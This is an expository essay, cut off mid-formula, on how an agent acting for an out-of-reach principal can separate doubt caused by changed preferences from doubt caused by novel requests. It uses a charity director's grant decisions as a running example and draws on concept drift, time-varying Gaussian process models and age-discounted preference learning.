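# Changed Preferences or New Circumstances: Two Sources of Doubt About an Absent Principal's Wishes

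## Two reasons to become less sure of what someone wants

In economics and law, an agent is someone or something that acts for a principal, as a trustee does for a beneficiary, a deputy for a manager, or a software assistant for its user. While the two can talk, the agent can check its guesses about what the principal wants. Once the principal is out of reach, the agent has only the record of the principal's past answers, each with its date and the situation it concerned.

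An agent in this position usually grows less sure of the principal's wishes as the weeks pass, and this can happen for two reasons. The principal may have changed, so that the old answers no longer hold. Or the new requests may differ from anything the principal ever ruled on, so that the old answers are still correct but don't cover them. In both cases, an onlooker would see the agent hesitate more in the third month than in the first. The remedies differ, however, because the agent can discover a change in the principal by asking an old question again, whereas filling a gap in the record requires an answer to a new question.

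### The charity and its director

Suppose the director of a small charity has decided every grant request from local groups herself for three years. The record holds 200 of her decisions, 160 on equipment (freezers, laptops, a second-hand van) and 40 on outings for clubs and schools. She then goes away for twelve weeks, nobody can reach her, and an agent decides in her place. The agent must decide each request as she would if she saw it that day. The problem is the same whether the agent is a colleague or a computer program.

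In week 12, a food bank asks for £1,500 to replace a broken freezer. The director has answered dozens of similar requests and nearly always said yes. In week 1, three days after she left, a tenants' association had asked for £1,500 to help sue its landlord. The charity has never paid for a lawsuit, and the record doesn't show whether she considers litigation a proper use of its money or a dispute it should stay out of.

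The agent should worry more about the tenants' request than the freezer request, unless it has a particular reason to expect that the director has changed her mind about freezers. Three days after leaving, she almost certainly holds the views she left with, but the agent never knew her view of lawsuits. She had approved freezer requests for three years, so in week 12 the agent is likely to go wrong only if she has since changed her mind. An agent that considers only elapsed time, trusting the record a little less each week, would worry more about the freezer request, which is one sign that elapsed time alone is a poor guide.

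The ranking depends on the facts. If the director had gone away to study how charities waste money, twelve weeks might be plenty of time for her to turn against freezers. If the tenants had written in week 12, the agent would have had both reasons for doubt.

### Situations, answers and noise

A little notation keeps the two reasons apart. Let x stand for the situation, meaning everything about a choice that the agent observes and can describe: who is asking, for what, how much, and what else the charity has on its books. Let f_t(x) stand for the principal's underlying answer to situation x at time t. The answer y that she would actually give is then

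y = f_t(x) + ε,

where ε is answer noise, the variation in her answers to one question when nothing about her has changed. If she answers with a sum of money, f_t(x) is the sum around which her answers would centre. If she answers yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, f_t(x) is the probability that she says yes. A director who looks at the same museum trip on a Monday and again on a tired Friday may approve it once and refuse it once, without having changed at all.

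Preferences have changed between two dates s and t if f_s(x) and f_t(x) differ for the same, fully described x. The change can be local, so the director may lose her enthusiasm for outings but feel the same about freezers. Noise makes preference change hard to detect. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), a review of prediction methods for changing environments, says that any such method must distinguish real change from noise, since a one-off deviation calls for no adjustment. If the director refused a single freezer, that would be weak evidence that her preferences had changed.

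Novelty is how far x lies from the situations in the record, regardless of the time t. A request that repeats one from three years ago has no novelty, while the tenants' request is highly novel on the day it arrives. The agent may still guess correctly about a novel request, but it has less evidence for its guess. The notation also relies on the director having an underlying answer to every request, and she may not have formed one about lawsuits yet.

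Dropping the subscript t treats a person's wishes as fixed. This assumption is common in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that existing techniques represent a person's changing wishes by one fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. They also ask which version of a person an assistant should serve. In their example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. They compare eight ways of settling such conflicts and find that each either tends to reward the AI for influencing people in undesirable ways or is too cautious to be practical. The charity's case is simpler because the director left no instruction to disregard her later wishes,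 so her answer at the time of the decision, f_t(x), is the natural target. An agent that cannot reach her also has little chance to influence her.

### Covariate shift and its counterpart

Statisticians draw the same distinction when a model learns from one set of cases and is then used to make predictions about another. They write P(x) for how often each kind of input occurs and P(y|x) for how the outcomes are distributed given the input. For the charity, P(x) is the mix of requests that arrive, and P(y|x) is how the director answers a given request. In covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "concept shift" for the reverse case, in which P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same.

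A change in preferences changes P(y|x), whether or not the mix of requests also changes. But P(y|x) can also change without a change in preferences. If the director's answers about sums of money merely became more erratic, P(y|x) would change while f_t(x) stayed the same. This would be added noise in the answers, not a change in preferences.

Suppose 50 requests arrive while the director is away, and when she returns she marks the ones she would approve. The table compares her past decisions with two possible scenarios. The numbers are invented and don't include noise.

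| | In the record | Covariate shift | Preference change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment approved | 144 of 160 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Outings approved | 12 of 40 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| All requests approved | 156 of 200 (78%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |

Her approval rate falls from 78% to 54% in both cases. In the middle column, her preferences are unchanged, but she gets more requests for the outings she never much liked. In the last column, the mix of requests is unchanged, but she has become less keen on equipment. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022), which deals with estimating flow rates from changing data, notes that the two kinds of shift cannot be distinguished using the outcomes y alone. The agent also needs the situations, so the record has to keep each answer together with the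 request that prompted it.

The term covariate shift comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed cases may differ in make-up from the population of interest. His definition, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote it, mentions only that the distribution of x differs. Later definitions, including the one in Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), state explicitly that P(y|x) remains unchanged. However, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that uses the term for the opposite case, a change in P(y|x).

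Machine learning has another pair of names for this distinction. Gama and colleagues call a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift, and *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (2025) still uses both terms. The survey's example is a reader of property news who is looking for an apartment. The drift is virtual if a new editor changes the style of the articles, or a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, while the reader's interests stay the same. It is real if the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, so that holiday homes become relevant and dwelling houses no longer are. Only real drift makes the old rule for sorting the articles obsolete. *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) points out that knowledge from before a virtual drift may remain valid after it, so treating both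 drifts alike can be a mistake. An agent that discards its old freezer decisions because the post is now full of outings loses good evidence.

Under covariate shift the director's answers stay the same, so the shift would not be a problem for an agent that had learned her actual rule. Shimodaira showed that when a model has the right form, ordinary fitting is best in large samples even under covariate shift. Problems arise when the model is only an approximation, good where the data are dense and poor elsewhere. Suppose every equipment request in the record was for less than £3,000, and the agent has learned "approve equipment". That rule works on the record but may fail badly on a £20,000 minibus, even though the director's preferences have not changed. Shimodaira's remedy for an imperfect model gives more weight to observed cases that are relatively more common in the population of interest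 than in the record, regardless of their dates.

Covariate shift and novelty are related, but covariate shift concerns the whole mix of requests, while novelty concerns a single request. In the table's middle column, the mix has shifted a good deal, but no request is of a new kind. One tenants' association among fifty applicants hardly changes the mix, but it still has no precedent.

P(x) and P(y|x) may also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this case aside because they thought it was rarer than the others and so hard that they considered it impossible to solve. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, assume instead that real shifts combine both kinds. This is the safer assumption for a twelve-week absence, in which the post changes and the director has new experiences that may change what she wants. They make the problem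 manageable by comparing P(y|x) only over the overlap, meaning situations that are common enough in both periods. Freezers are in the overlap but the lawsuit is not, so a later answer from the director about lawsuits could not show on its own that she had changed her mind, because there is no earlier answer to compare it with.

### When the principal has learned something

Everything so far depends on the phrase "fully described". Widmer and Kubat's *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993), an early source for the two kinds of drift, uses "virtual" more broadly than later work does. It applies the term to any drift that occurs in the computer's model and not in the world, including drift caused by descriptions that omit relevant features. Cai and colleagues likewise count unrecorded factors among the causes of an apparent change in P(y|x). The charity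 could easily have this problem. If the director has always refused large grants when reserves are low, and the agent's descriptions leave out the reserves, a bad quarter will make her preferences seem to have changed.

The same difficulty is sharper when the principal learns something new. Suppose that in week 5 the director reads an evaluation which found that most donated freezers are unused within a year. She cares about hungry families as much as ever, but she would now turn the food bank down. Many people would say that she has only learned a fact and that her preferences are the same. Carroll and colleagues lean toward this view, and find it strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when only their beliefs about the world have. But their formal framework leaves the question open. Methods that learn what people want from their feedback also pick up beliefs, moods and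 passing appetites, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate these from preferences.

For an agent working from a record, the workable convention is to count a change of answer as preference change when it comes from something the principal has learned, unless that information is listed as part of the situation. If the agent has never heard of the evaluation, the food bank's request looks the same in week 12 as it would have before the director left. Her answer to it is different, so f_t(x) has changed. If the agent has also read the evaluation and notes its existence against each freezer request, then x itself is new. The agent's doubt now comes from novelty, because she never ruled on a freezer request with that fact attached.

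The convention is useful because the agent can apply it without knowing the director's thoughts. It also fits what the agent is able to do. The agent can reason about an evaluation it has read, but an evaluation that only the director has read does not change the request, so the agent will learn of its effect only from a fresh answer or some other news of her. The drawbacks are that "preference" takes on a wider meaning than its everyday one, and that the boundary between changed preferences and new circumstances depends on how the requests are described. Two agents serving the same director could disagree about whether she had changed, and each could be correct by its own description of the requests.

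If x included the date or the director's state of mind, every changed answer would belong to a new situation, so f would never vary and no change would count as a change in preference. Carroll and colleagues consider this approach for AI systems. A designer can treat the person's state of mind as part of the state of the world and write a single reward function over both, but must still decide which state of mind to use when evaluating a given action. The date itself therefore stays out of x, as do opinions the agent cannot observe. Facts tied to a date can be included, such as the start of winter or the three freezers the same food bank has already had this year. Carroll and colleagues doubt that someone's reward function has changed when they decline a second breakfast right after the first. Likewise, a director who refuses a fourth freezer may be answering as she always would have in that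 situation.

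## What goes wrong when confidence depends only on elapsed time

The agent always knows how long the director has been away, so elapsed time is the easiest thing to base its confidence on. Time-only decay is any rule that lowers confidence as time passes and considers nothing else. Such a rule can be sensible for a single question that stays the same, but it goes wrong when the agent applies it to a stream of requests whose mix is also changing.

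### Three rules for one fixed question

Would the director give a food bank £1,500 for a freezer? Suppose she has answered this question many times, and Δ weeks have passed since she left.

Under a half-life rule, an old answer loses half its weight every h weeks, so after Δ weeks it keeps 2^(−Δ/h) of its original weight. With a 30-day half-life, an answer from the day she left keeps 14% of its weight at the end of the twelve weeks. The rule suits someone who is equally likely to drop an old view in any week, because the chance that the view has survived then shrinks by the same fraction each week.

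While the director is away, every answer in the record ages by the same amount, so all the weights shrink by the same factor and a weighted average of the answers doesn't change. The agent becomes less sure only if it combines the answers with something whose weight stays fixed, usually a prior, meaning what the agent would believe if it had no record at all. Suppose the record holds 38 approvals and 2 refusals for freezers, all from shortly before she left, and the prior counts as one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal. On the first day the agent puts the chance of a yes at 39 in 42, or 93%. After twelve weeks the 40 real answers count for only 5.7, the prior still counts for 2, and the estimate has fallen to 83%.

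Two other rules treat the director's support for the freezer as a number on a continuous scale. They track the agent's best guess at that number (the mean) and its uncertainty (the variance). We set the scale so that the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 is the support one would expect from a typical director. The mean and variance on the day she leaves are m0 and V0.

The return-to-prior rule follows from a model that Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use for finding the best option when the rewards keep changing. At each step, the quantity of interest keeps most of its old value and takes in a little of a fresh random draw g from the prior:

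f_{t+1} = √(1 − ε) · f_t + √ε · g

The number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much changes per step. Multiplying a quantity by √(1 − ε) multiplies its variance by 1 − ε, and the fresh draw adds ε, so after one step the variance is (1 − ε)V0 + ε, which equals 1 − (1 − V0)(1 − ε). After Δ steps,

variance = 1 − (1 − V0)(1 − ε)^Δ and mean = m0(1 − ε)^(Δ/2).

The added-uncertainty rule assumes a random walk instead. Each week the director's support changes by a random amount with variance q and is as likely to rise as fall. The best guess therefore stays at m0 while the variance grows to V0 + qΔ. The table shows both rules for a director whose support for freezers starts well above average, with V0 = 0.1 and ε = q = 0.03 per week.

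| | Day she leaves | Week 12 | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to prior: best guess | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Return to prior: variance | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Added uncertainty: best guess | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Added uncertainty: variance | 0.1 | 0.46 | 3.22 |

The two rules hardly differ at week 12. After two years, return to prior predicts almost the same preferences for the director as for a stranger, whereas added uncertainty still predicts that she favours freezers but allows that she may have moved a long way in either direction. Return to prior therefore suits enthusiasms that wear off, and added uncertainty suits changes that last, such as a conviction she forms after reading an evaluation. Added uncertainty eventually fails because its variance grows without limit, while her grants must lie between zero and the charity's whole budget. Both rules also assume that preferences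 change at a steady rate, so neither describes someone who holds a view for ten years and drops it after a single bad experience.

The choice between them can matter a great deal. Brunzema, von Rohr and Trimpe (2022), in *On Controller Tuning with Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, compared them on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. They call the rules "Back-2-Prior" and "Uncertainty-Injection", terms they trace to Van Vaerenbergh, Lázaro-Gredilla and Santamaría (2012). At each step a program chose the controller's settings, observed a noisy cost, and used one of the two rules to decide how much to trust its earlier observations. Partway through, the friction in the pole's bearing rose and stayed high. In the table below, regret is the total gap between the cost of the chosen settings and the lowest cost possible at the time. The figures are averages over 25 runs of 300 steps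 each.

| | Return to prior | Added uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, two settings to tune | 265.94 | 86.1 |
| Regret, four settings to tune | 802.45 | 242.40 |
| Unstable controllers, two settings | 11.72 | 2.0 |
| Unstable controllers, four settings | 17.84 | 4.28 |

Return to prior did worse than leaving the original settings alone, which would have given a regret of 164.09. With four settings, added uncertainty also did worse. Return to prior failed because, as old observations faded, settings that the program had already found to be bad began to look worth trying again. An agent that used this rule for long enough would start to reconsider grants that its director had turned down for years.

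Friction that rises and stays high is the kind of change that added uncertainty assumes, so the experiment measures how much a wrong assumption worsens performance. It doesn't show whether people change as bearings do. When Brunzema and colleagues gave both programs the information that the cost was bowl-shaped in the settings, neither produced an unstable controller in the two-setting problem. Return to prior with this information, at 47.85, also beat added uncertainty without it. Both programs kept track of which settings each observation concerned, so they used the situation as well as the time.

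### A director who never changes

Now let the requests vary, and suppose the director's preferences don't change at all. In every week the agent decides 5% of familiar requests wrongly and 40% of novel ones. The share of novel requests rises steadily from 10% in week 1 to 60% in week 12, perhaps because word is getting round that the charity exists. If p is the novel share, the average error is

0.05(1 − p) + 0.40p.

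The table scales this up to 200 requests a week, far more than a small charity would get, to keep the numbers whole.

| | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar requests | 180, with 9 errors (5%) | 80, with 4 errors (5%) |
| Novel requests | 20, with 8 errors (40%) | 120, with 48 errors (40%) |
| All requests | 200, with 17 errors (8.5%) | 200, with 52 errors (26%) |

Someone who knows only the week of each decision and whether it proved right will fit a line that puts the chance of error at 8.5% in week 1 and raises it by about 1.6 percentage points a week. For the food bank's freezer in week 12, the line gives a 26% chance of error, but the actual chance is 5%. For the tenants' lawsuit in week 1, it gives 8.5%, but the actual chance is 40%. If an agent relied on this line and held back every decision with an estimated chance of error above 15%, it would decide everything itself through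 week 5, including lawsuits, and hold back everything from week 6 on, including decisions about freezers.

The rule nevertheless passes the usual check for calibration, which is that events given a 26% chance should happen about 26% of the time. In week 12 the rule gives every request a 26% chance of error, and 52 of the 200 decisions are wrong. It overestimates the number of errors among familiar requests by 16.8 and underestimates the number among novel ones by the same amount, so the two mistakes cancel exactly. They also cancel in all the other weeks. A reviewer who checked the forecasts week by week would therefore see the problem only if they separated the familiar requests from the novel ones.

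The director would answer the old questions the same way as before, but the weekly totals could mislead the reviewer into thinking her views had changed. The agent's lead over a coin toss, which gets half of all yes-or-no decisions right, falls from 41.5 percentage points to 24 in eleven weeks, halving about every 14 weeks. The reviewer might therefore report that the director's views have a half-life of 14 weeks and suggest asking her the old questions again, which would not make the agent any better at lawsuits.

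The rule reflects how fast novel requests arrive, which depends on the applicants. Suppose that during the director's next absence a newspaper article about the charity raises the share of novel requests to 60% by week 4. The average error is then 26%, but the rule predicts 13%. If the share instead stays at 10% throughout, the average error in week 12 is still 8.5%, but the rule predicts 26%. The director's preferences and the agent's skill with each kind of request are the same in all these cases. Only the mix of requests differs, which is an example of covariate shift. Elapsed time is an accurate proxy for that mix only while the mix changes on the same schedule as before.

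### Discounting old preference data by age

The same idea appears in the training of language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt in which someone has marked the better one. It trains the model to make the better response more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was in a reference copy. Ordinary DPO gives a judgement from three years ago as much influence as one from yesterday.

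In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) propose non-stationary DPO, which discounts old judgements. It multiplies each pair's contribution to the training loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time step of the judgement, T is the present step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to giving each judgement's weight a fixed half-life, which is about 13.5 steps when γ = 0.95, a value they used in several experiments. In a dataset that covers 100 steps, the oldest judgements would count for 0.6% as much as the newest, and the whole dataset would carry about as much weight as 20 undiscounted steps.

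Son and colleagues' theory lets preferences change suddenly or gradually, as long as the total change stays below a known limit B. For a simplified class of models with d parameters, they bound the loss from imperfect learning using γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), so the method discounts older data faster when B is larger. The formula has no term for changes in the prompts because they assume that the mix of prompts stays the same. The method is therefore designed for preference change without covariate shift, the reverse of the example with the unchanging director.

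The experiments match this assumption. One uses survey questions on global issues. The preferred answers follow opinion in the United States for the first third of the 100 steps, then a blend of two countries, then opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third. The researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. They tested the trained model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on new questions, counting the second country's opinions as correct. Non-stationary DPO picked the preferred response more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that ordinary DPO could in principle learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

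In other experiments the judgements came from reward models, which are programs that score responses. The researchers switched from one reward model to another partway through the data, for example from one that rewarded helpfulness to one that rewarded safety. When the switch came late and reversed most of the judgements, non-stationary DPO outperformed ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points. Ordinary DPO had mostly learned the old preferences, since most of the data reflected them. When the switch was gradual, non-stationary DPO still did better by over 10 points.

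These results are good evidence that discounting by age helps when preferences have changed and the questions have not, but they don't show that an agent could choose the right discount without help. In the experiments on helpfulness and safety, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which they knew because they had chosen it. An agent whose principal is out of reach doesn't know whether a change has happened, or when.

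When preferences stayed the same, non-stationary DPO did as well as ordinary DPO, so giving older judgements less weight did no harm. But that comparison used 10,000 judgements scattered at random over the time steps, so the recent ones covered much the same topics as the old. Suppose one of the charity's 200 decisions, made three years ago, did concern a lawsuit. If the director's preferences haven't changed, that decision is the agent's best evidence of how the director would respond to the tenants' request, but a half-life of 30 days would reduce its weight to practically nothing.

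### Agents that weight their notes by age

Many AI agents keep notes on their users between conversations, and some give old notes less weight. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes time-based forgetting as considering only when a memory was created. The search tool in the AI agent OpenClaw gives dated daily notes a half-life of 30 days but exempts curated files such as USER.md, according to its *Memory search* documentation. The tool multiplies the age factor by measures of relevance and importance, so the ranking doesn't depend on time alone. The age factor changes the order of the notes but not which ones qualify. A note's low rank is therefore a poor measure of how likely the user is to have changed her mind.

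*Memoria* (Sarin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar weighting to facts about a user's traits and preferences. The system stores each fact as a short, dated statement, retrieves the 20 closest in meaning to the user's question, and weights each by e^(−ax), where x is the statement's age. This is meant to let a recent preference override an older one that contradicts it. On a benchmark of long conversations, the system correctly answered 87.1% of questions about a single session and 80.8% of questions about facts that had since been updated. A rival system that used the same method of matching texts by meaning, but no age weights, scored 84.2% and 79.4%.

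Sarin and colleagues credit the age weights for the lead, but their own settings make that doubtful. They rescale the ages so that the newest statement has x = 0 and the oldest x = 1, and they set a to 0.02. The oldest statement therefore keeps e^(−0.02), or 98%, of the newest one's weight, a difference that seems too small to settle a contradiction. The two systems also store and summarise conversations differently. The test had 70 questions of the first kind and 78 of the second, so the lead is about two questions of the first kind and one of the second.

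When an absent principal makes no new statements, every existing statement ages by the same amount and the rescaled ages don't change. The weights are therefore the same after twelve weeks of silence as after one day. They can make the agent rely more on newer statements than on older ones, but they can't make it less sure of the whole record.

### When elapsed time is enough

A time-only rule is adequate for a standing question. If the food bank makes the same request for tinned food every month, the agent meets no new situations and only has to consider whether the director still approves. Return to prior or added uncertainty may then work well, depending on whether her changes tend to last. Bogunovic and colleagues recommend their model for functions that vary at a steady rate, though they report that it also worked for others. In their tests on artificial and real data, gradual forgetting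 did better than discarding all earlier data at regular intervals, and both clearly beat treating old and new data alike.

Averages are sometimes enough. A trustee who wants to know how many of the agent's decisions the director will have to reverse on her return can use the line from 8.5% to 26%, provided that new kinds of request keep arriving at the same rate as before. If the record lists dates and answers but not the requests themselves, the agent has little besides elapsed time on which to base its confidence. An expiry date for the agent's authority also depends only on time, but as a safeguard it doesn't need to estimate the error on any particular request.

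Simple rules also need little data. *CAMeR* (2026), which describes a memory system for language-model agents, tried replacing a fixed decay factor of 0.99 with a separate rate for each memory. A small neural network with 81 parameters predicted the rate from the memory's current weight and how often and how recently the agent had used it. The paper concluded that the network would need more training data to beat the fixed factor. A charity with 200 decisions has even less reason to fit an elaborate model of how its director changes.

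*Caching for the Future* (2026) takes a middle course by sorting an agent's memories into types and giving each type its own rate of decay. Under this scheme, the director's views on this summer's outings might be out of date within weeks, while her ruling on which groups count as local could stand for years. Separate rates are an improvement if the agent knows which views change quickly. But a decay rate applies only to an existing answer, and the record has none about lawsuits, so no choice of rate will show the agent in week 1 that its guess about the tenants has a 40% chance of being wrong.

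## A model with separate terms for novelty and change

The agent needs a model in which elapsed time and novelty can each weaken the link between an old answer and a present request. Statisticians have such a model for functions that change over time. It uses a Gaussian process, which specifies how strongly the answer to one question informs the answer to another.

### How one answer informs another

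Before the agent reads the record, it describes its belief about the director's support for each of two requests, one for a freezer and one for a laptop, by a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 is again the support expected from a typical director. It also expects her support for the two to be correlated, with correlation ρ, because a director who likes buying equipment will probably favour both. If the agent learned that her support for the freezer was exactly m, its best guess for the laptop would become ρm, and its variance would fall from 1 to 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 leaves a variance of 0.19, while a correlation of 0.5 leaves 0.75, a reduction of only a quarter.

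The agent never learns m exactly, because her answers contain noise. If the noise has variance σ², then after an answer y about the freezer, the agent's belief about the laptop has

best guess = ρy/(1 + σ²) and variance = 1 − ρ²/(1 + σ²).

A Gaussian process does the same for every possible request at once. *Bayesian Optimization for Dynamic Problems* (Nyikosa, Osborne and Roberts, 2018) defines it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. Besides the means, the agent needs only a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance for any pair of requests. With every variance set to 1, as here, this is the correlation ρ. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the two requests and l is a length-scale the agent must choose or learn.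 If freezer requests differed only in price and l were £1,000, two requests £1,000 apart would have a correlation of 0.61, and two requests £3,000 apart would have almost none.

With many recorded answers, the formulas become

best guess = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = 1 − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

The vector y lists the answers, k lists the correlation of the new request with each recorded one, and K is the table of correlations among the recorded requests. I is the identity matrix, which adds the noise to each answer separately. The inverse of K + σ²I prevents double counting, so a fortieth freezer decision adds little to the other 39. These formulas are exact when the director answers with a number, such as a score for each request. For plain approvals and refusals, the agent has to approximate, but it uses the correlations in the same way.

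### Adding time to the kernel

Bogunovic and colleagues apply the return-to-prior rule to all questions together, so f and the fresh draw g become whole functions, with a value for every request. Each g comes from the same Gaussian process as the original f, so similar requests undergo similar changes. The fresh draws have no connection with anything earlier, so the only link between past and present is what survives of the old function, which shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ε) per step. After Δ steps, the correlation between an old answer's underlying value and the present one is therefore

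ρ × (1 − ε)^(Δ/2).

The first factor depends only on the two situations and the second only on the time between them. If this product takes the place of ρ in the formula for a single noisy answer, the variance becomes

1 − ρ²(1 − ε)^Δ/(1 + σ²).

A little algebra splits this into three terms, which add up to the same total:

- novelty: 1 − ρ²
- change: ρ²[1 − (1 − ε)^Δ]
- noise: ρ²(1 − ε)^Δ · σ²/(1 + σ²)

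The novelty term is the doubt that would remain if the agent could ask the director the old question today as many times as it liked. The change term has a factor of ρ² because a change in her view of freezers matters less for a request that has little to do with freezers. When both kinds of doubt are present, taking the terms in another order could divide the total differently. This order suits an agent that wants to know how much doubt it could remove by repeating the question.

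### Equal doubt, different questions

Suppose the record holds a single answer, about a freezer, from the day the director left, and the noise variance σ² is 0.1. Suppose also that she changes quickly, with ε about 0.11 a week, so that (1 − ε)^Δ has fallen to 0.25 by week 12. The food bank's freezer request in week 12 is the old question again, so ρ = 1 and the variance is

1 − 0.25/1.1 = 0.773.

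Now take the tenants' lawsuit in week 1. Let its correlation with the freezer request be 0.5, on the grounds that a generous director would lean towards both, and ignore the three days since she left. Then ρ² = 0.25 and (1 − ε)^Δ = 1, and the variance is again

1 − 0.25/1.1 = 0.773.

The agent's best guess is also the same for both requests. If her old answer was a score of 1.5, that guess is 0.68, so the agent holds exactly the same belief about each. But change contributes 0.75 to the variance for the freezer, while novelty contributes that amount for the lawsuit. Noise contributes the remaining 0.023 in each case.

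Suppose the director now telephones, and the agent has time for one question. If it repeats the freezer question in week 12, it gets a fresh and direct answer to the request it has to decide. An answer with noise σ² reduces a variance v to vσ²/(v + σ²), which here is

0.773 × 0.1/0.873 = 0.089.

If she telephones in week 1 and the agent repeats the freezer question, it gets a second answer to something it already knew fairly well. Two answers given at nearly the same time are worth one answer with half the noise, so the variance for the lawsuit becomes

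1 − 0.25/1.05 = 0.762.

Even if she answered the freezer question a thousand times, the variance for the lawsuit would not fall below 0.75. The table also includes the lawsuit in week 12, when the agent has both reasons for doubt, and the effect of asking about the lawsuit instead of the freezer.

| Request to decide | Before the call | After the freezer question | After the lawsuit question |
|---|---|---|---|
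| Freezer, week 12 | 0.773 | 0.089 | 0.630 |
| Lawsuit, week 1 | 0.773 | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Lawsuit, week 12 | 0.943 | 0.772 | 0.090 |

An agent that stored only the total of 0.773 could not choose between the two questions, so it has to keep the correlations that produced the total. In the bottom row, the freezer question removes nearly all the doubt that the twelve weeks added but leaves the doubt that was already there in week 1.

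More recorded answers would not have replaced the call. If the director had answered the freezer question 40 times on the day she left, the variance in week 12 would be 0.751 instead of 0.773, because all 40 answers miss whatever has changed since. In *This Too Shall Pass*, Bardou, Thiran and Ranieri (2024) use this kind of redundancy to decide which observations a program can delete. They compare its predictions for all situations from now on with and without an observation, and delete it if the difference is small. By that test, the agent could delete the fortieth freezer answer long before it deleted the only decision on a lawsuit, even if both were equally old. In *BOBA*, Kelly, Thomas and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that methods which delete by age alone discard useful information and have to repeat exploration.

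### What researchers have proved about the model

Ten years later, Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, keep the model unchanged and prove stronger guarantees for a program that uses it to make choices. At each step the program picks an option and sees a noisy reward, and its regret is again the gap to the best option available. They show that, with a squared exponential kernel and a long enough run, the average regret per step is at most on the order of ε^(1/4), where ε is the rate of change, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bogunovic and colleagues had proved a bound of ε^(1/6). To halve the guaranteed regret, the function must therefore change 16 times more slowly, compared with 64 times under the older bound.

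A function that keeps changing is never fully known, so no method can avoid regret entirely. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that any method's average regret is at least proportional to ε, even if the method sees the whole function at every step. Where the best achievable regret lies between ε and ε^(1/4) remains unsettled.

The guarantees do not apply to the charity, because they assume a reward at every step and the absent director sends none. Mandl and Kekkonen do cover observations that arrive only every Δ steps, which have the same effect as raising the rate of change to 1 − (1 − ε)^Δ. If the director changed by 3% a week and answered a question every twelve weeks, the change between answers would be 31%. The simulations also bear on the value of asking, since the programs with the lowest regret gave uncertain options a larger bonus when the function changed slowly. Mandl and Kekkonen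 explain that what a program learns then stays useful for longer.

Mandl and Kekkonen assume that ε is constant and given to the program. In practice, somebody has to estimate it. Bogunovic and colleagues choose the value that makes the recorded data most probable. They obtained ε = 0.03 per reading from three days of data, recorded every ten minutes by 46 temperature sensors. Nguyen, Masrani and colleagues (2020) also learned ε from data in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization of the Thermodynamic Variational Objective*, where they used the model to adjust settings while another model was training.

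In a simulation by Bogunovic and colleagues with a true ε of 0.01, regret rose slowly as the program overestimated ε. A slight underestimate did no harm, but larger underestimates raised regret rapidly, and regret was highest when the program assumed no change at all. Guessing high therefore seems safer when, as in the simulation, the program receives a fresh observation at every step. The charity's agent has to rely on its guess for twelve weeks. With one old freezer answer and σ² = 0.1, an ε of 0.03 gives a variance of 0.37 in week 12, and an ε of 0.06 gives 0.57, so an agent that guessed high could hold back freezer grants for no good reason.

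The model's variance also doesn't reflect how surprising an answer is. It depends only on which questions the director answered and when, while her answers y affect only the best guess. If she telephoned and refused a freezer of the kind she had always approved, the agent's best guess would change, but its variance would fall just as much as if she had said yes. A human deputy would more likely conclude that she was changing faster than expected. The agent could draw the same conclusion by re-estimating ε, or it could discard its old data after a large enough surprise, as *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues, 2022) proposes.

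### A stable part and a changing part

Like the half-life rule, the multiplied kernel eventually makes every old answer worthless. With ε at 0.03 a week, a three-year-old decision on a lawsuit would have a squared time factor of 0.009, and the variance for an identical lawsuit today would be 0.992. This is a drawback because many of a person's views last for decades, and the director's reluctance to go to court may be one of them.

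An alternative is to add two functions,

f_t(x) = g(x) + h_t(x),

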